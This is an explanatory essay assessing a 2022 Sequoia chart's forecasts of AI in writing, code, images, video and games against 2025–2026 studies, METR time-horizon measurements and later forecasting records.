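As of December 2026, AI has beaten professionals in blind comparisons of short writing and advertising pictures, and it can match skilled programmers on self-contained coding tasks. Nobody has shown that it can write a better novel or build a better finished product than professionals can, and its playable worlds are still closer to demonstrations than to games. The chart's last column is for 2030, four years away, so it is too early to count unmet forecasts as misses.

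### Text: better than professional writers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, ran a test close to the one needed to judge the chart. They asked writers from leading American creative writing programmes for passages of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions. Then 28 of the writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written. The writers never saw their own work.

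The trained writers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time, and the general readers about 57%. The paper gives these results as odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82, which look more dramatic because they divide the AI's odds of being chosen by the human's. The researchers then trained GPT-4o further on the complete works of each of 30 authors. With these models, the trained writers chose the AI passage 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. The fine-tuning had removed habits such as clichés, which had put off the trained writers in particular. Fine-tuning cost a median of $81 per author.

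The task suited the fine-tuned models because the professional writers had to imitate someone else's voice instead of using their own, as they usually do, and because a 450-word passage doesn't need a coherent plot. Chakrabarty and colleagues thought the models of the time could not sustain a long narrative without human help. On the other hand, all three models date from 2024 and are far behind today's. In a follow-up paper in 2026, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed the expert writers, some of whom lost confidence in their own taste after learning that they had preferred the machine's writing.

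Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) got a similar result from general readers with a much weaker model. They mixed real poems by ten poets, from Chaucer to Sylvia Plath, with the first poems that ChatGPT 3.5 wrote in each poet's style. Their 1,634 participants correctly identified whether a poem was by a human or AI 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A second group of 696 people rated the AI poems higher than the real ones for qualities such as rhythm and beauty, but gave lower ratings when told that a poem came from AI. Porter and Machery suggested that the AI poems were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the real ones for incoherence produced by AI. People who read difficult poetry for pleasure would probably judge differently.

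The choice of judge matters so much because general readers barely agree with each other. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the quality of the unmodified models' passages, agreement was 0.41 among the trained writers and 0.08 among the general readers. A 57% preference among people with such different tastes is a poor guide to what any one of them will like, but it could still matter to a publisher who sells to all of them. An ordinary chatbot had therefore met the forecast for short fiction in the public's judgment but not in other writers', while a fine-tuned model had met it in both.

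Most professional writing isn't literary, and OpenAI's GDPval test covers more of this non-literary work. It uses tasks from 44 occupations, including journalists, editors and lawyers. Experienced professionals supply tasks from their own jobs, and others in the same occupation compare the AI's version with a human's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI launched the test in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied about 48% of the time. GPT-5.2 reached 71% that December and GPT-5.5 about 85% in April 2026. These figures slightly overstate progress toward the chart's forecast of "better" work, because they include ties. GPT-5.2 won outright only about half the time. The tasks also come with full instructions and all the necessary files, while a working writer often has to find out what the client wants.

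### Code: better than full-time developers

METR measures an AI model's coding ability by how long the tasks it can do take a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals first do most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that links a task's length to the model's chance of success, and the model's time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. The model usually needs much less time than the person.

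The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, when *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ уже обгоняет программистов. Но есть одна проблема, которую не решить кодом* that METR often could not find experts who could beat the best models.

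These tasks are tidier than a developer's job. Each has a clear goal and needs no knowledge of earlier decisions, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. In earlier work, METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

OpenAI's figures for its own staff's work are much lower. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), in October 2026 its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but Udinmwen (2026) points out in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model for users.

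A success rate of just under half on tasks of around three hours implies a time horizon of somewhat less than three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. Part of the gap may come from whose working time defines a task's length. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, so they would finish a given task faster than METR's outsiders, and the task would count as shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) takes the gap as evidence that forecasts built on METR's chart are "badly misleading". Naam's comparison implies that OpenAI's agents were 80% reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

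However, neither OpenAI's 46% nor Naam's 12 minutes compares AI with a developer. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam addresses, and human researchers also abandon many attempts. Judging the chart would require knowing how often a full-time developer would have succeeded at the same tasks.

AI has probably already met the forecast for programs with a precise specification and good tests. But the chart forecast a finished product, and building one also requires deciding which features are worth having. Models are weaker at this kind of judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This fits Huang and Grady's 2024 argument that AI improves fastest where a program can check the answer.

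### Images: better than artists, designers and photographers

The best evidence on images comes from advertising. Jochen Hartmann, Yannick Exner and Samuel Domdey, in *The Power of Generative Marketing*, had seven image models make more than 10,000 marketing pictures based on 2,400 human-made ones. People rated the best models' pictures higher than the human-made ones for quality, realism and aesthetics. The researchers also gave freelancers and the models the same creative briefs, and the best AI pictures beat the freelancers' on creativity and on how well they followed the brief. They then ran banner advertisements that people saw more than 173,000 times. The most successful AI banner got up to 50% more clicks per view than one with a professional stock photograph.

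A stock photograph is a fairly low bar, because the photographer took it without knowing what the advertisement would be for. The 50% also describes the best AI picture rather than a typical one. But generating a hundred pictures and keeping the best costs an advertiser less than one photo shoot, so the best picture may be the right comparison for this use.

The blogger Scott Alexander ran a looser test on fine art in 2024. About 11,000 readers tried to tell which of 50 pictures were made by humans and which by AI, and the median reader identified 60% correctly. Their two favorite pictures were AI-generated. Alexander had picked AI pictures that lacked the usual giveaways, so the result shows how good AI art can be when a person with taste selects it.

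By about 2024, AI had therefore met the forecast for advertising pictures, as judged by the public. There is much less evidence for design. A chair has to be comfortable and possible to manufacture, and clicks and readers' votes don't test either requirement.

### Video and games: personalised films and an AI Roblox

Video and games are the furthest from their 2030 forecast. AI can make personalised scenes and small worlds, but they are short and most wouldn't hold anyone's attention for an evening.

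The most relevant technology for games is the world model, which generates an environment that responds to a user's actions in real time. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, generates a world from a text description at 24 frames a second. It bases each new frame on earlier frames and the user's latest movement. It stores no map, so if the user turns away from a house and then back, it has to redraw the same house from earlier frames. Genie 3's worlds stayed consistent for a few minutes, but it could retain details for only about one minute. In January 2026, Google opened a version called Project Genie to American subscribers of its most expensive plan and limited each session to 60 seconds. Users could walk or fly around, but the worlds had no real goals or rules.

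Roblox, by contrast, started with a working game platform. In February 2026 it released a test version of a tool for making objects that function as well as look right. A player who asks for a car gets a body and four separate wheels, and can drive it. At first the tool had only two templates, one for cars and one for single-piece objects. Roblox also described research on world models that would let players generate whole places as they explore them, which is very close to what the chart forecast. The hard part is keeping those places consistent, because Roblox is a social platform. If ten friends enter a generated castle, they all need to see the same castle, and it has to be there when they come back.

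Film-makers have already used AI for longer work. A small team used it for most of the animation in *Where the Robots Grow*, a film of almost 90 minutes released in 2024. Netflix used generative AI to show a building collapsing in its 2025 series *El Eternauta*, and its co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, said the shot took a tenth of the usual time. Neither work was personalised, and people chose and assembled the shots. The closest thing to the chart's forecast is Showrunner, a service from the startup Fable that lets users describe a cartoon episode and put themselves in it. It shows that personalised video is possible, but in short cartoon scenes rather than full films.

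### “This is AGI”

In January 2026, as in 2023, Huang and Grady announced that the future had arrived early. Sequoia Capital's *2026* begins by telling founders that “your dreams for 2030 just became possible for 2026”. Its main claim is that coding agents were already artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, but Huang and Grady defined it as “the ability to figure things out”. Their example is an agent that spends 31 minutes looking for someone to promote a company's product to programmers. It checks job titles, conference talks and Twitter accounts, rules out two of three finalists and drafts an email to the third.

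The essay does not mention the 2022 chart and gives no evidence about novels, photographs or films. It lists AI products that customers can already “hire”, including Harvey's product as a junior lawyer, but includes no tests of how well they do the job.

Huang and Grady based their forecast on METR's data. They wrote that agents could probably work reliably for about 30 minutes and that the length of task they could handle was doubling about every seven months. They concluded that agents would reliably complete a full day's expert work by 2028, a year's by 2034 and a century's by 2037. The arithmetic is roughly right. Going from half an hour to an eight-hour day takes four doublings, or 28 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

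The seven-month doubling time, METR's long-run figure for progress since 2019, soon looked too long. Horizons grew from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is about 4.8 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. At seven months each, those doublings would have taken 33 months. In January 2026, METR updated its tasks and estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days, or 4.3 months, since 2023 (METR 2026). Kinniment and colleagues now estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If Sequoia's 30 minutes doubled at that rate, agents would reach a day's work in March 2027 and a century's in 2031. The 2031 date can't be tested without a century-long task, and it mostly shows how sensitive such extrapolations are to the doubling time.

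The 20-month comparison is weakened because METR measured its two ends with different tasks. The old set had too few tasks that the best models still failed, so readings above 16 hours were unreliable. METR added 36 harder tasks, but Antipov reports that for 31 of them experts estimated how long a person would need, because timing people would have cost too much. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, shows how uncertain the readings had become by March, when Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a plausible range from 5 to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March thought this much too low. In November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to the January prediction, although it was measured on harder tasks.

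A 50% success rate is also far below the reliability that Huang and Grady described. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who doesn't know in advance which tasks it will get right has to check everything. Huang and Grady allowed for this by starting at 30 minutes when the best measured horizon was about five hours. So the 27-hour result shows that their growth rate was too low, but it doesn't show that agents can do a day's work reliably, and they fell far short of that on OpenAI's real tasks.

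A month earlier, Sequoia had published a very different outlook, *AI in 2026* by David Cahn, another of its partners, which predicted a "Year of Delays" for both data centres and AGI. Cahn wrote that the new consensus in Silicon Valley was that AGI would arrive in the 2030s at the earliest, and he expected this view to spread during 2026. He also expected people and companies to keep adopting AI quickly. The two essays disagree partly about what "AGI" means, since an agent that finds a good job candidate is AGI by Huang and Grady's definition but not by most others.

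However, Cahn was wrong about the direction of forecasts. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their dates closer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think AI will probably become good enough in 2027 for a company to prefer it to the world's best human AI researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down. Previously, the member of the group who expected the fastest progress had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Their new forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate of how fast one company, Anthropic, is progressing, so it could easily change again.

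### Whether Sequoia's error was typical

Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd graded 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Even Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year, and models had scored 94% by September.

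The leaders of AI companies were the exception, having expected slightly too much. Huang and Grady also stood to gain from optimism, but their 2022 chart was too cautious about text, code and advertising pictures, and their 2026 doubling time was too cautious as well. Todd's results may not apply to films and games, because he scored forecasts with clear numbers and deadlines, and the chart gave neither for a film good enough to watch to the end.
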